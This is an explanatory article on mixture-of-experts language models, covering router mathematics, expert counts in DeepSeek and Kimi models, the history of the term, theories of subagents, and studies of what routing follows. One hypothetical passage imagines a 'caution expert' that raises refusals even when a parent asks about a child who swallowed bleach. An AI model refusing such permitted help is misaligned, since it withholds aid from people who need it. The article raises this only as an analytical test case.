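# Do the experts in mixture-of-experts models behave like specialized subagents?

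## How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture of experts is a neural network in which part of the computation is divided among many parallel subnetworks, called experts. A small learned component, the router, picks a few experts for each piece of input. Developers of large language models use this design because it lets a model have far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than it uses on any one word. The name suggests a team of specialists, and some people have asked whether the experts are also subagents, meaning parts of the model with aims of their own. The answer depends largely on what an expert receives, what it returns and how long it stays in use.

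A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a vector called the hidden state. In DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the hidden state is a list of 7,168 numbers that passes through 61 layers (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the hidden state of "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward network then processes each token's hidden state separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

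After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

### From router scores to an output

A mixture-of-experts layer changes the feed-forward part of a transformer and keeps attention the same. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes current designs as replacing the single feed-forward network with n separate ones and using a router to activate k of them.

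Write x for the hidden state of one token when it reaches this part of the layer. The router is a matrix W with one row per expert, and multiplying it by x gives one score per expert. These scores are the router logits:

h = Wx

Each logit measures how closely x lines up with one expert's row. This is a very small computation. With 256 experts and 7,168 numbers in x, the matrix has about 1.8 million entries, a few percent of the size of a single expert in DeepSeek-V3. Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the highest logits and drops the others. A softmax then turns the surviving logits into weights that sum to 1:

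gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ), where j runs over the k selected experts

Finally, each selected expert Eᵢ processes x, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

The residual stream then carries x + y to the next layer. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) gave the same rule for language models, except that it also added some random noise to the logits.

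Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2, and a token's logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1. Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores, so they run and experts 3 and 4 do not. Since exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, expert 1 gets a weight of 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73 and expert 2 gets 0.27. For simplicity, suppose hidden states have only two numbers, expert 1 returns (4, 0) and expert 2 returns (0, 2). The layer's output is then 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54). The experts don't vote on this output, and later layers receive only the sum, with no record of which expert contributed which part.

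Developers vary the weighting rule. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), a study of what routers respond to, describes a common version that applies the softmax to all the experts' logits before selecting any experts. The weights in the example would then be 0.64 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.12 would be dropped. DeepSeek-V3 passes each logit through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and then rescales the selected values to sum to 1, which would give 0.55 and 0.45. None of these functions changes the order of the scores, so the same two experts run in every case, although developers' load-balancing corrections can change which experts are selected.

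Training updates the router and the experts together, using one loss for the whole model. An expert that the router doesn't select for a token gets a weight of zero, so that token's error doesn't update the expert's parameters.

Some designs also include a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router decides. DeepSeek-V3 has one in each mixture-of-experts layer, and writing S for it, the layer's full result is

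x + S(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

The shared expert's output carries no router weight. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this expert is meant to keep knowledge that every token needs always available, so that the routed experts store fewer duplicate copies of it. Some developers consider this unnecessary. The survey gives the example of Qwen3-235B-A22B, which selects 8 of 128 experts in a layer and has no shared expert, so common abilities have to form among the routed ones. The practical difference between shared and routed experts is small enough that DeepSeek treats V3's shared expert as a ninth routed expert, which the router always picks, when its servers generate text.

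### Experts across tokens and layers

In the models discussed here, the router selects experts again for every token at every layer that has them. *Slicing and Dicing* notes that a router can also choose once per sequence or once per document, but DeepSeek and the developer of Kimi K3, another large model, use per-token selection. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with experts and uses 8 routed experts in each, which makes 464 expert calls for one token and 232,000 for an answer of 500 tokens. An expert that runs on one word of a sentence may not run on the next, and no expert receives a whole question and returns an answer to it.

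Expert 12 in one layer has no special connection to expert 12 in the next. Each layer has its own experts and router, all of which start training from random values, and an expert's number is only its position in a list. In the plain layer described above, reordering the experts and the rows of W to match would not change the model's behavior. An expert can influence later layers only through what it adds to the residual stream, where its contribution mixes with everything else.

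An expert keeps no memory between tokens. Once training ends, its parameters are fixed, and the same x always yields the same output. Earlier text can affect that output only because attention may already have added information about the text to x. DeepSeek relies on this lack of memory when serving V3. It places duplicates of the busiest experts on additional chips to spread the work, and it revises the list of duplicates periodically, for example every ten minutes. A duplicate needs only the expert's parameters. Any continuity a model shows over a long conversation must come from the text so far and from what attention retrieves from it.

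Some routers follow a fixed rule instead of a learned one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation of models, describes three initial layers that assign experts by applying a fixed formula (a hash function) to the token's identity number. In those layers, the word "bank" goes to the same experts in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The feed-forward networks in those layers have the same form as those in later layers, and the report also calls them experts.

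### The size and number of experts

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Its first three layers have ordinary feed-forward networks, and each of the other 58 has one shared expert and 256 routed ones, for a total of 58 × 256 = 14,848 routed experts. Each expert consists of three matrices connecting the 7,168 numbers of the hidden state to an inner layer of 2,048, so it has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048, or about 44 million, parameters. That is about one part in 15,000 of the model, but the routed experts together hold about 654 billion parameters, or 97% of the total. Most of what the model has learned from its training text must therefore be in the experts as a group.

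Models from 2026 have more experts per layer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 384 routed experts in each of 61 layers and selects six of them per token. That allows about 4.3 trillion different groups in a single layer, so the design does not fix which experts are selected together, although the router may come to favor some groups during training.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, activates 16 of 896 experts, according to its launch post (Kimi, 2026). Its model card lists 93 layers, all but one of them with experts. The experts are smaller than DeepSeek's because the model uses a design that *LatentMoE* (2026) introduced. The layer first compresses the hidden state, in this case from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and the routed experts work on the compressed version. The saving allows for more experts.

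| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with experts | 58 | 61 | 92 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 384 | 896 |
| Routed experts used per token in each layer | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| Shared experts per layer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Routed experts in the whole model | 14,848 | 23,424 | 82,432 |
| Parameters per routed expert (approx.) | 44 million | 66 million | 33 million |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
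| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 49 billion | 104 billion |

The number of experts in each whole model and the parameters per expert are calculated from the dimensions the developers published. The Kimi K3 calculation assumes that each expert has three matrices, as in the DeepSeek models, and the result fits the published total.

Both of the 2026 models also depart from the plain running sum described earlier. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, DeepSeek-V4 widens the residual path, while Kimi K3 connects residuals across layers and weights them by an attention score. Little changes for the experts, which still receive one vector per token and return one vector.

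### Where the name comes from

The term "expert" is older than modern language models, and it originally described something closer to what the word suggests. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) addressed a problem with training one network on several different subtasks, which is that learning one subtask interferes with what the network has learned for another. The paper proposed training several complete networks side by side, with a gating network (an early form of the router) to decide which of them to use for each training case. Every expert received the input and tried to produce the whole answer.

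Much of the paper concerns how to score the experts. Let d be the correct output for a training case, oᵢ the output of expert i, and pᵢ the probability that the gate gives to that expert. Previous systems, including one that Jacobs had helped to design, scored the blended answer:

E = ‖d − Σᵢ pᵢoᵢ‖²

Under this rule each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave behind. When one expert changes, the error facing all the others changes too, and the system tends to settle on solutions that use many experts for each case. Jacobs and colleagues wanted the experts to compete, so they scored each one's answer separately:

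E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

This function is low when the gate gives a high probability to an expert whose own answer is close to d. When the gate gives two experts equal probability, training puts more weight on correcting the one whose answer is closer to d. For example, if their squared distances from d are 1 and 4, the exponential terms are 0.61 and 0.14, so the corrections carry weights of 0.82 and 0.18. Training also raises the gate's probability for the better expert on similar cases, so a small initial advantage grows. Nowlan and Hinton (1991) reported in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that the trained gate nearly always gave a probability close to 1 to a single expert on each case.

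Jacobs and colleagues trained the experts to recognize four vowels, using recordings of 75 speakers reduced to two frequencies per sound. Each expert could draw only a straight line between classes. The four vowels form two pairs that are easy to confuse, and the experts divided the task by pair. In one run, a single expert separated the vowels of "heed" and "hid", while two others shared the second pair and together traced its slightly curved boundary. The mixtures were no more accurate than ordinary networks (every system got 90% of the test cases right), but they needed about half as many passes through the data. Each mixture had four or eight experts, but only two or three were still in use at the end of any run.

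Nowlan and Hinton extended the task to ten vowels and varied what the gate received. When it received only the two sound frequencies, the experts divided the vowels by tongue position, and one expert always took all four front vowels. When the gate received the speaker's identity, the experts specialized roughly in men, women and children. In a typical run, one expert took 84% of the men and another took 87% of the children, while the women were spread more widely. The experts themselves received the same two frequencies in both setups, so their specialization depended on the information available to the gate. This finding is relevant to routers that consist of a single matrix applied to a hidden state.

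In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues kept the name "mixture of experts" but changed most of its meaning. Earlier mixtures had usually been the entire model. Shazeer and colleagues instead placed a layer of experts between two recurrent layers, which were then standard for text, and they credit a 2013 paper by Eigen and colleagues with the idea of using mixtures as components of a deeper network. The layer ran once for each position in the text and could select different experts each time. In one series of experiments, they varied the number of experts from 4 to 4,096, each with about a million parameters, but used only four per position. The largest of these models had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) than models that used a similar amount of computation. Selecting only a few experts was meant to increase the model's capacity without adding much computation.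 Without correction, the gate kept selecting the same few experts, so this paper and most later work add some form of load balancing.

The rule for combining outputs also changed, which matters for the comparison with agents. The 2017 layer adds its experts' outputs together, as the blended systems of 1990 did, and limits the number of experts to a fixed k instead of using competition to select the best answer. The experts have no correct answer to aim at, because they sit in the middle of the model and training compares only the final prediction with the text. Each expert returns a partial adjustment to a vector that many other components also adjust. The output of an expert in DeepSeek-V3 therefore can't be marked right or wrong on its own, as a 1991 expert's answer about a vowel could.

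The *DeepSeek-V4* report uses both the older and the newer sense of "expert". After the initial training, DeepSeek trained separate versions of the model for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using rewards suited to each area. It then trained a single model to imitate them all. The report also calls these versions experts, but they are complete language models, and each version of V4-Pro would contain its own set of 23,424 routed experts.

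## What an expert would have to do to count as a subagent

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong compared the experts in a language model to the agents in computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, which describes the mind as a collection of small processes. The commenter imagined a model that could identify which expert had produced which text. Each paragraph would belong to the expert with the most control over it, and experts named Alice and Bob could thank each other, disagree and ask each other for replies. The model could then trace a mistake or an insight to the expert responsible.

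Vladimir Nesov replied that experts are just small feed-forward networks inside each layer. Each one does a single step of computation, which he considered too little to implement much that is meaningful. He also thought individual experts are only vaguely associated with coherent concepts. The first writer agreed and withdrew the comparison.

Nesov also estimated that each expert in DeepSeek-V3 has about 30 million parameters. The correct figure is about 44 million, because each expert has three matrices and he counted only two. His main point still holds, because an expert still makes only one pass over one vector. But size doesn't determine whether something is an agent. Researchers discuss thermostats as a borderline case, even though a thermostat is far simpler than an expert.

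### What people mean by a subagent

Minsky's agents are closer to experts than this exchange suggests. In the prologue to *The Society of Mind*, Minsky writes that each agent can only do "some simple thing that needs no mind or thought at all". *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) compares agents in scale to a simple subroutine or data structure. According to Singh, Minsky and his collaborator Seymour Papert considered agents too simple to understand the languages of most other agents, so Minsky's agents couldn't have held Alice and Bob's conversation either. An unpublished draft from 1976 did, however, describe "sub-persons" whose discussions really happen. Minsky called a group of agents that together do what none could alone an "agency". An expert may well resemble one of Minsky's agents, but that is no reason to think it has aims.

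Minsky required more for having a goal. His example in *Intentions*, a later section of the book, is Builder, a system that stacks toy blocks. To show that it wants a tower, Builder would have to persist in stacking and also contain something like an image or description of a tower. The preceding section, *Difference-Engines*, describes a type of machine that has both persistence and such a description, based on a program that Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s. The program compared a description of the present situation with a description of the desired one, listed the differences, and applied a technique to the most serious of them. Minsky observed that when something blocks a goal-directed system, the system seems to remove the obstacle, go around it or turn it to advantage. He later called this trait resourcefulness and listed it beside aim and persistence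 in *Intentions and Goals*.

More recent writing on subagents starts from the behavior of the whole system. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) considers a system that will trade a cheese pizza for pepperoni or mushroom, and either of those for a pizza with both, but will never trade pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. The system isn't indifferent between the two, since it would then swap them freely. No single scale of value fits these choices, but they fit a committee in which one member values only pepperoni and the other only mushrooms. The committee accepts a trade only if neither member's utility falls. Wentworth argues that some committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles.

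This argument shows that a committee would make the same choices as the system, but not that the system contains a committee. A language model that chose this way might have two mechanisms with vetoes or a single mechanism that computes the whole pattern, and in either case the mechanisms wouldn't have to correspond to the model's experts.

Wentworth has since changed his mind about part of the argument. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he co-wrote, argues that subagents with vetoes would do better by making contracts. Suppose two subagents prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first ranks anchovy below both and the second ranks it above both. The first vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and the second vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up that veto with a suitable probability, they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.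 Enough such contracts turn the group into a single utility maximizer. The subagents wouldn't necessarily have to do the bargaining, because a designer, evolution or neural network training could adjust their preferences beforehand. A model's overall behavior is therefore only weak evidence for or against subagents, so claims about experts have to be tested by examining the experts directly.

Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency: A Missing Piece in AI Alignment* discusses systems, such as a corporation and its departments, where it is useful to treat both the whole and the parts as agents. This standard comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating something as an agent when attributing beliefs and desires to it helps predict what it does. Kulveit suggests that training could produce an AI with parts that track different things, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and he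 accepts either "cares" or "predicts" as a description of what such a part does. The choice of word matters a lot for experts, because a part that detects harmful requests and passes on the result could be essential to a model's safety without favoring any outcome.

One commenter objected that the components of future AI systems will have different capabilities and tendencies, but that having these doesn't make a component much like an agent. The commenter thought that people can model a mind as a set of agents, but that doing so doesn't help much. Kulveit expects the first AI systems with general, human-like intelligence to be composite in about the way a human mind is, and he pointed out that a group, such as a university's tea appreciation society, can have some agency without being powerful. The objection still seems to set a fair requirement for calling an expert a subagent. The label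 has to help predict something that a plainer description, such as "this network adds this vector when it receives this input", does not.

Agency can also be divided into goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan and the means to act, and separate systems can supply each of these. A navigation app, for example, plans a route to a destination that its user chooses. An expert might similarly store facts about a situation or contribute one step to a plan, and so supply part of the model's agency without having a goal of its own.

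### A test based on consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would probably change it if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

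Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter lowers the 0.9 to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the two probabilities swap and the mouse should start choosing left.

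The criterion includes a control in which the experimenter cuts the connection between the mouse's choice and its position, then moves the cheese again. An agent would have no reason to change its choice, because the choice no longer has any effect, but a device that simply turns toward the smell of cheese would still turn. Testing experts requires this control because an expert's output normally changes whenever its input hidden state does. The change counts as adaptation only if it depends on what the output will cause.

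Thermostats show how strict the criterion is. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an ordinary thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't consider the finished thermostat an agent. But the thermostat together with its design process qualifies, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The rock doesn't qualify even on this broader view, because nobody shaped it to fit the pipe. A more elaborate thermostat would qualify without its designers if it measured the effect of its own switch and reversed its rule when turning the heater on made the room colder.

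A trained expert has fixed parameters, so on the strict reading it is in the same position as the ordinary thermostat. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) are too, since they would pursue a different policy only after retraining, as Kenton and colleagues point out. A language model can partly get around this. If its prompt includes the information that a tool now works differently, its outputs can change while its parameters stay the same. An expert could contribute to that adjustment only if attention had already brought the information into the hidden state it receives.

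Including the training process makes the test too easy to pass. Training would have produced a different expert if the expert's output had affected the loss differently, but the same is true of every other trained matrix in the model. Kenton and colleagues' method also treats decisions that serve the same utility as decisions of the same agent. Since one loss trains all the experts, this rule would probably group them into a single agent.

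A system can contain separate agents, as in the paper's example from reinforcement learning. One component, the critic, estimates the reward for each available action, and another, the actor, uses those estimates to pick an action. Write R for the actual reward and Y for the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The actor's utility is Y, while the critic's is −(R − Y)², which is highest when the estimate is exactly right. If actions started to have different effects on the world, the critic would adapt directly, while the actor would adapt only once the critic's estimates had changed. The method identifies two agents here, but only one when the modeler describes the same system with fewer variables. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. An expert could therefore be an agent inside a larger agent, but it would need its own objective to optimize.

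### Five checks for an expert

Together these accounts suggest five checks that help distinguish three kinds of part. A subroutine performs a fixed operation when called, without choosing among outcomes. A specialist handles a narrow range of inputs or tasks. A subagent is a part that people can usefully describe as pursuing a goal and adapting its outputs to reach it. The categories overlap, since a spell-checker is both a subroutine and a specialist, and a subagent could also have a specialty. The subroutine and specialist columns each show what to expect from a part that fits only that category.

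| Check | Subroutine | Specialist | Subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router selects it by situation or aim, not by token | Can pass | Can pass | Passes |
| It has one coherent role | Usually passes | Passes | Passes |
| Its outputs favor the same outcome across contexts | Passes if its fixed operation happens to suit every context | Can pass | Passes |
| It adapts when its usual means fail | Fails, apart from built-in fallbacks | Fails, apart from built-in fallbacks | Passes |
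| It can conflict with other experts over outcomes | Can only push in an opposing direction | Can only push in an opposing direction | Passes |

Suppose researchers find an expert that often runs when people ask about poisons or tell a coding assistant to delete files, and nickname it the caution expert. They could first check what makes the router select it. If the expert runs on the word "poison" in a song title as readily as in a request for a recipe, the router is probably responding to the word. If the router responds to the situation, the expert should also run on "how many of these can I take at once?", which contains no alarming word. A stricter test is whether the router responds to the model's aim. If so, the expert would run when the model is trying to prevent an overdose, but not when it is writing a villain's lines about the same pills. Even that result wouldn't show that the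 expert is an agent, since a smoke alarm also goes off in the right situation without having aims.

The nickname could also be misleading. Researchers who tested only dangerous prompts might not notice that the expert also processes closing brackets and Portuguese verb endings, and so has no single role. If instead nearly everything it processes involves some kind of risk, it would be a specialist in risk. But it might only mark text as risky for later layers to use, which is closer to Kulveit's "predicts" than to his "cares".

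Favoring an outcome is different from producing the same output every time. Suppose the caution expert makes a refusal more likely whenever it runs. For most dangerous requests, this looks like a tendency to protect people. But if a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach, a refusal could leave the child worse off. If the expert still makes a refusal more likely, it has a fixed effect on the model's words, and the protection was a side effect. If it makes first-aid advice more likely here and refusals more likely elsewhere, its outputs differ but favor the same outcome. The expert would then have a motivation in the minimal sense of a stable tendency to favor some outcomes over others. This would still not be enough for agency, because training could have stored a suitable effect for each familiar kind of case.

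The check on adaptation is the hardest to pass, and it follows most directly from Minsky's remark about obstacles and the criterion in *Discovering Agents*. Researchers could block the phrases the model normally uses to refuse, then let it continue. A caution subroutine would go on adding the same vector to no effect, while a caution subagent would help produce another protective response, such as a warning or a question about the person's safety. The obstacle should be one that training didn't cover, since a subroutine can have a stored fallback.

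Where the adaptation happens also matters. Suppose other parts of the model detect that refusal has failed, select a warning instead, and send the expert a hidden state that already reflects this choice. Then the model has adapted, but the expert has only processed a new input. The expert itself adapts only if its input carries the information that refusal has failed and its own computation uses that information to select another way of preventing harm. This would be hard to do in one pass through a small network, and is easier to imagine in a group of experts spread over several layers.

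Two experts can push a model's output in opposite directions without being in conflict over the outcome. The layer adds its experts' outputs together, so a caution expert may lower the probability of a full answer while another expert raises it. For this to be a conflict over the outcome, the caution expert's later contributions would have to change in a way that restored the safer result if researchers strengthened the other expert's output. Two experts in the same layer run in parallel and never receive each other's output for the current token. In a standard model, one could respond to the other only after the model had generated another token and read it back.

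Researchers may need to apply the same checks to groups of experts, since a goal could be spread over several experts without being present in any one of them. But they would have to choose the group before looking at the results, because a model like DeepSeek-V3 has so many experts that a search afterwards could probably find a set to fit almost any description.

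## Checking whether routing follows tokens, syntax or position

If an expert were a subagent, the router would have to select it because of the situation or the model's aim. A router might instead respond only to the current word, its grammatical role or its place in the text. Researchers have tested these simpler explanations since 2017, nearly always with the same basic procedure.

### Counting what each expert receives

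Researchers run ordinary text through a trained model and record which experts the router selects for each token in each layer. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers and uses two of eight experts in each, so the record for one token is 64 expert numbers. The researchers then sort the tokens into labeled groups, such as nouns or tokens near the start of a text, and count how many from each group went to each expert.

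Raw counts can mislead because some kinds of token are much more common than others. Suppose a layer sends each token to a single expert, and expert 7 receives 1,000 of 10,000 tokens.

| Kind of token | Number in the text | Number sent to expert 7 | Share of expert 7's tokens | Share of the text | Ratio of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 3,000 | 300 | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Punctuation | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 10% | 0.4 |
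| Numbers | 200 | 120 | 12% | 2% | 6.0 |
| Everything else | 5,800 | 540 | 54% | 58% | 0.9 |

Expert 7 receives numbers at six times their base rate. Equivalently, it handles 60% of the numbers but only 10% of all tokens. It receives more than twice as many nouns as numbers, but nouns make up 30% of its tokens and 30% of the whole text, so an expert that received tokens at random would show the same share. "The number expert" would still be a poor name for expert 7, because 88% of the tokens it processes are something else.

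Many researchers use a simpler base rate, the share each expert would get if the router spread tokens evenly. The plots in *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open model with 64 experts per layer, mark this rate at 8/64 = 12.5% for OLMoE and 2/8 = 25% for Mixtral. This base rate works only if the experts receive about the same number of tokens. An expert that takes 40% of all Mixtral's tokens would exceed 25% for most kinds of token, and so would seem to specialize in most of them. Lasy and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the mix of tokens an expert receives with the mix in the whole collection of texts.

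### Early lists of tokens

The first evidence came from lists of examples. Shazeer and colleagues studied an English-to-French translation model with 2,048 experts in the part that reads the English. They ranked the inputs in a training batch by the weight the gate gave each expert, and printed the words around the highest-ranked inputs for three experts. One expert's list was about researchers and innovation. Another list had "rapidly", "swift" and "quick", along with "static" and "volatile". The third had the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a central" and "taken a leading".

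That last list doesn't fit a router that responds only to the token, because "a" occurs in all kinds of English phrases and the top examples all came from one kind. The model's recurrent layers had added context before the gate selected experts. But the lists cover three of 2,048 experts, so they show only that such experts exist, and an expert's top-ranked examples may not resemble what it usually processes.

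*BASE Layers* (2021) listed the most frequent input tokens for selected experts in a language model with 128 experts, where each token went to one expert. Expert 42 received numbers, expert 125 received "his", "its" and "their", and expert 72 received forms of "to be". The paper concluded that the model assigned tokens to experts mostly on "fairly superficial signals". It also noted that assignments to many other experts depended on longer context and were harder to display, so a table of tokens tends to feature the experts that a few tokens can describe.

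*ST-MoE* (2022) examined a model with an encoder, which reads text, and a decoder, which writes it. Each had six expert layers with 32 experts per layer. The model learned by filling in blanks marked by placeholder tokens. Every encoder layer had at least one expert that mostly processed these placeholders, and some experts mostly received punctuation, verbs, proper names or numbers. *ST-MoE* reports that these examples were hand-picked and that many other experts had no clear specialty.

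The researchers found no meaningful specialization in the decoder, unlike in the encoder. They measured the difference using the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of placeholders that goes to expert i. The entropy is 0 when one expert gets them all and about 3.5 when 32 experts share them equally. The encoder layers scored between 1.2 and 2.2, equivalent to an even split among about three to nine experts. Every decoder layer scored 3.4, equivalent to about 30. The researchers suspected that the decoder's training text was too uniform for experts to specialize, since it contained a higher proportion of placeholders and the router handled it in smaller groups.

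A multilingual version of the model also had encoder experts for numbers, names and small grammatical words, but none for a particular language. One expert received both the English "for" and the French "pour". The researchers attributed the lack of language experts to load balancing, which they applied within groups of usually two to four sequences. Because a group might contain only one language, training pushed all the experts to handle every language. This result doesn't seem to hold for mixture-of-experts models in general. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that later models specialize by language in their early and late layers and share their middle layers across languages.

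### Syntax in Mixtral and tokens in OpenMoE

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, looked for experts on particular subjects, found no obvious ones, and suggested that the router was following syntax. They colored each token in a few samples of text by the expert the router selected for it. The word "self" in Python code often went through a single expert, as did "Question" in English, although both words consisted of several tokens. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers, where the hidden state is closest to the model's input and output. This part of their analysis rests on those few samples, without counts.

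In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made the much stronger claim that routing depends mainly on the token's identity and hardly at all on context. They trained their own open models with 32 experts in each expert layer, two of them active per token, and plotted where the router sent particular tokens. Nearly all occurrences of "ed" went to the same few experts, whether it ended "preferred" or "led". The same was likewise true of "an", whether it was a word or the start of "another". Similar tokens also went together, with "have", "has" and "had" among the top tokens of expert 30 and "can", "will" and "would" among those of expert 31.

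This explained some patterns that looked like subject expertise. Expert 21 received a large share of the code and mathematics, but it also received many equals signs and line breaks, which are common in both. Researchers can make a similar mistake when they interpret individual neurons inside experts, because texts on one subject share vocabulary. However, Xue and colleagues rank tokens by raw frequency, so their lists have the base-rate problem, with the line break near the top for several experts.

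They also compared versions of the model saved at different points in training and found almost identical preferences for "ed" and "an", even after a large cut in the proportion of code in the training text and a change in the training task. They argue that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending that token to an expert that hasn't raises the loss, so training sends it back. They inferred that routing settles during the first stage of training, but the saved versions were 200 billion tokens apart, too far apart to establish that timing.

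*FLAME-MoE* (2025) measured how many of the experts selected for a token at a given training step were also selected for it at the end of training. The overlap rose steeply in the first few thousand steps and passed 70% in most layers by the midpoint. Much of the routing in these models therefore settled early, but a substantial part was still changing halfway through training.

Xue and colleagues repeated the token plots on models from two other developers. DeepSeek-MoE showed the same strong pattern as OpenMoE, but Mixtral didn't. The researchers suggested that Mistral had built Mixtral by copying an existing ordinary model's feed-forward networks into the experts, which would leave the experts similar to each other and the hidden states already rich in meaning. Their source for this was a blog post, so it remains a guess.

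### Predicting grammar from routing

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, passing 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens) through each of six models. Linguists had already labeled the words by part of speech, and each token took its word's label, so "human" and "ities" in "humanities" were both labeled as nouns.

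They first measured how concentrated each part of speech was among the experts. In each layer, they found the k experts that received the most tokens of that part of speech, where k is the number of experts the model uses for each token, and calculated the share of those tokens that the k experts handled. They then trained a small neural network to guess a token's part of speech from only the sequence of experts that processed it.

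| Model | Experts used per layer | Share handled by the top k experts | Share if routing were even | Accuracy from all selected experts | Accuracy from the highest-scoring expert only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 52% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50% | 25% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48% | 12.5% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 44% | 9.4% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
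| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 39% | 6.7% | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 49% | 12.5% | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Punctuation was the most concentrated of the four categories Antoine and colleagues highlighted for Phi-3.5-MoE. In one layer, two of the 16 experts handled 85% of it. The even-routing column has the weakness described earlier, because a few busy experts would raise the scores for every part of speech. To correct for this, Antoine and colleagues also compared each expert's mix of parts of speech with that of the whole text. They still found differences in all six models, the smallest in DBRX and Mixtral and the largest in Qwen1.5-MoE.

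The accuracies show that a token's route carries a lot of grammatical information, but not that routers respond to grammar. Guessing the most common part of speech for each word form, ignoring context, gets 0.91, which is better than any of the routes. Routes that reflected only word identity could therefore be enough to produce accuracies this high. The data split adds to the problem, because the same word could appear in both the training and test sets. A test restricted to words like "run", which can be a noun or a verb, would separate grammar from word identity much better.

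### Three meanings of position

"Position" can mean how far into the text a token is, which token comes just before it, or the special status of a text's first token. The evidence for a link with routing differs a lot between these three meanings.

Of the three explanations, position has the weakest support. Xue and colleagues plotted routing by position and saw some tendency for routers to send neighboring positions to similar experts. Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, tested whether a router could detect position. They trained a classifier about as simple as a router on the vectors that enter OLMoE's first expert layer, using sequences of 256 tokens. It distinguished the first half of a sequence from the second with 91.7% accuracy, but it told odd positions from even ones only 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. It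 identified the exact position in 3.6% of cases, against 0.4% by chance. The router in that layer therefore has access to rough position, but the experiment doesn't show that the router uses it.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, examined what real routers can read. Since each score depends only on how the hidden state lines up with one expert's row in the router's matrix, any part of the hidden state that is perpendicular to every row has no effect on the scores. Ye and colleagues therefore split the hidden state x into a readable part and an unreadable part:

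x = x_readable + x_unreadable, where W x_unreadable = 0

They then tested how much information each part carried about position, token identity and language. In six models, all three were mainly in the unreadable part. The difference was largest in the middle layers and smaller in the earliest and final ones. Size may explain some of this difference, since the readable part of Qwen3-30B-A3B has at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions and so has less room for information of any kind. Still, the result makes it unlikely that position determines much of the routing in the middle layers.

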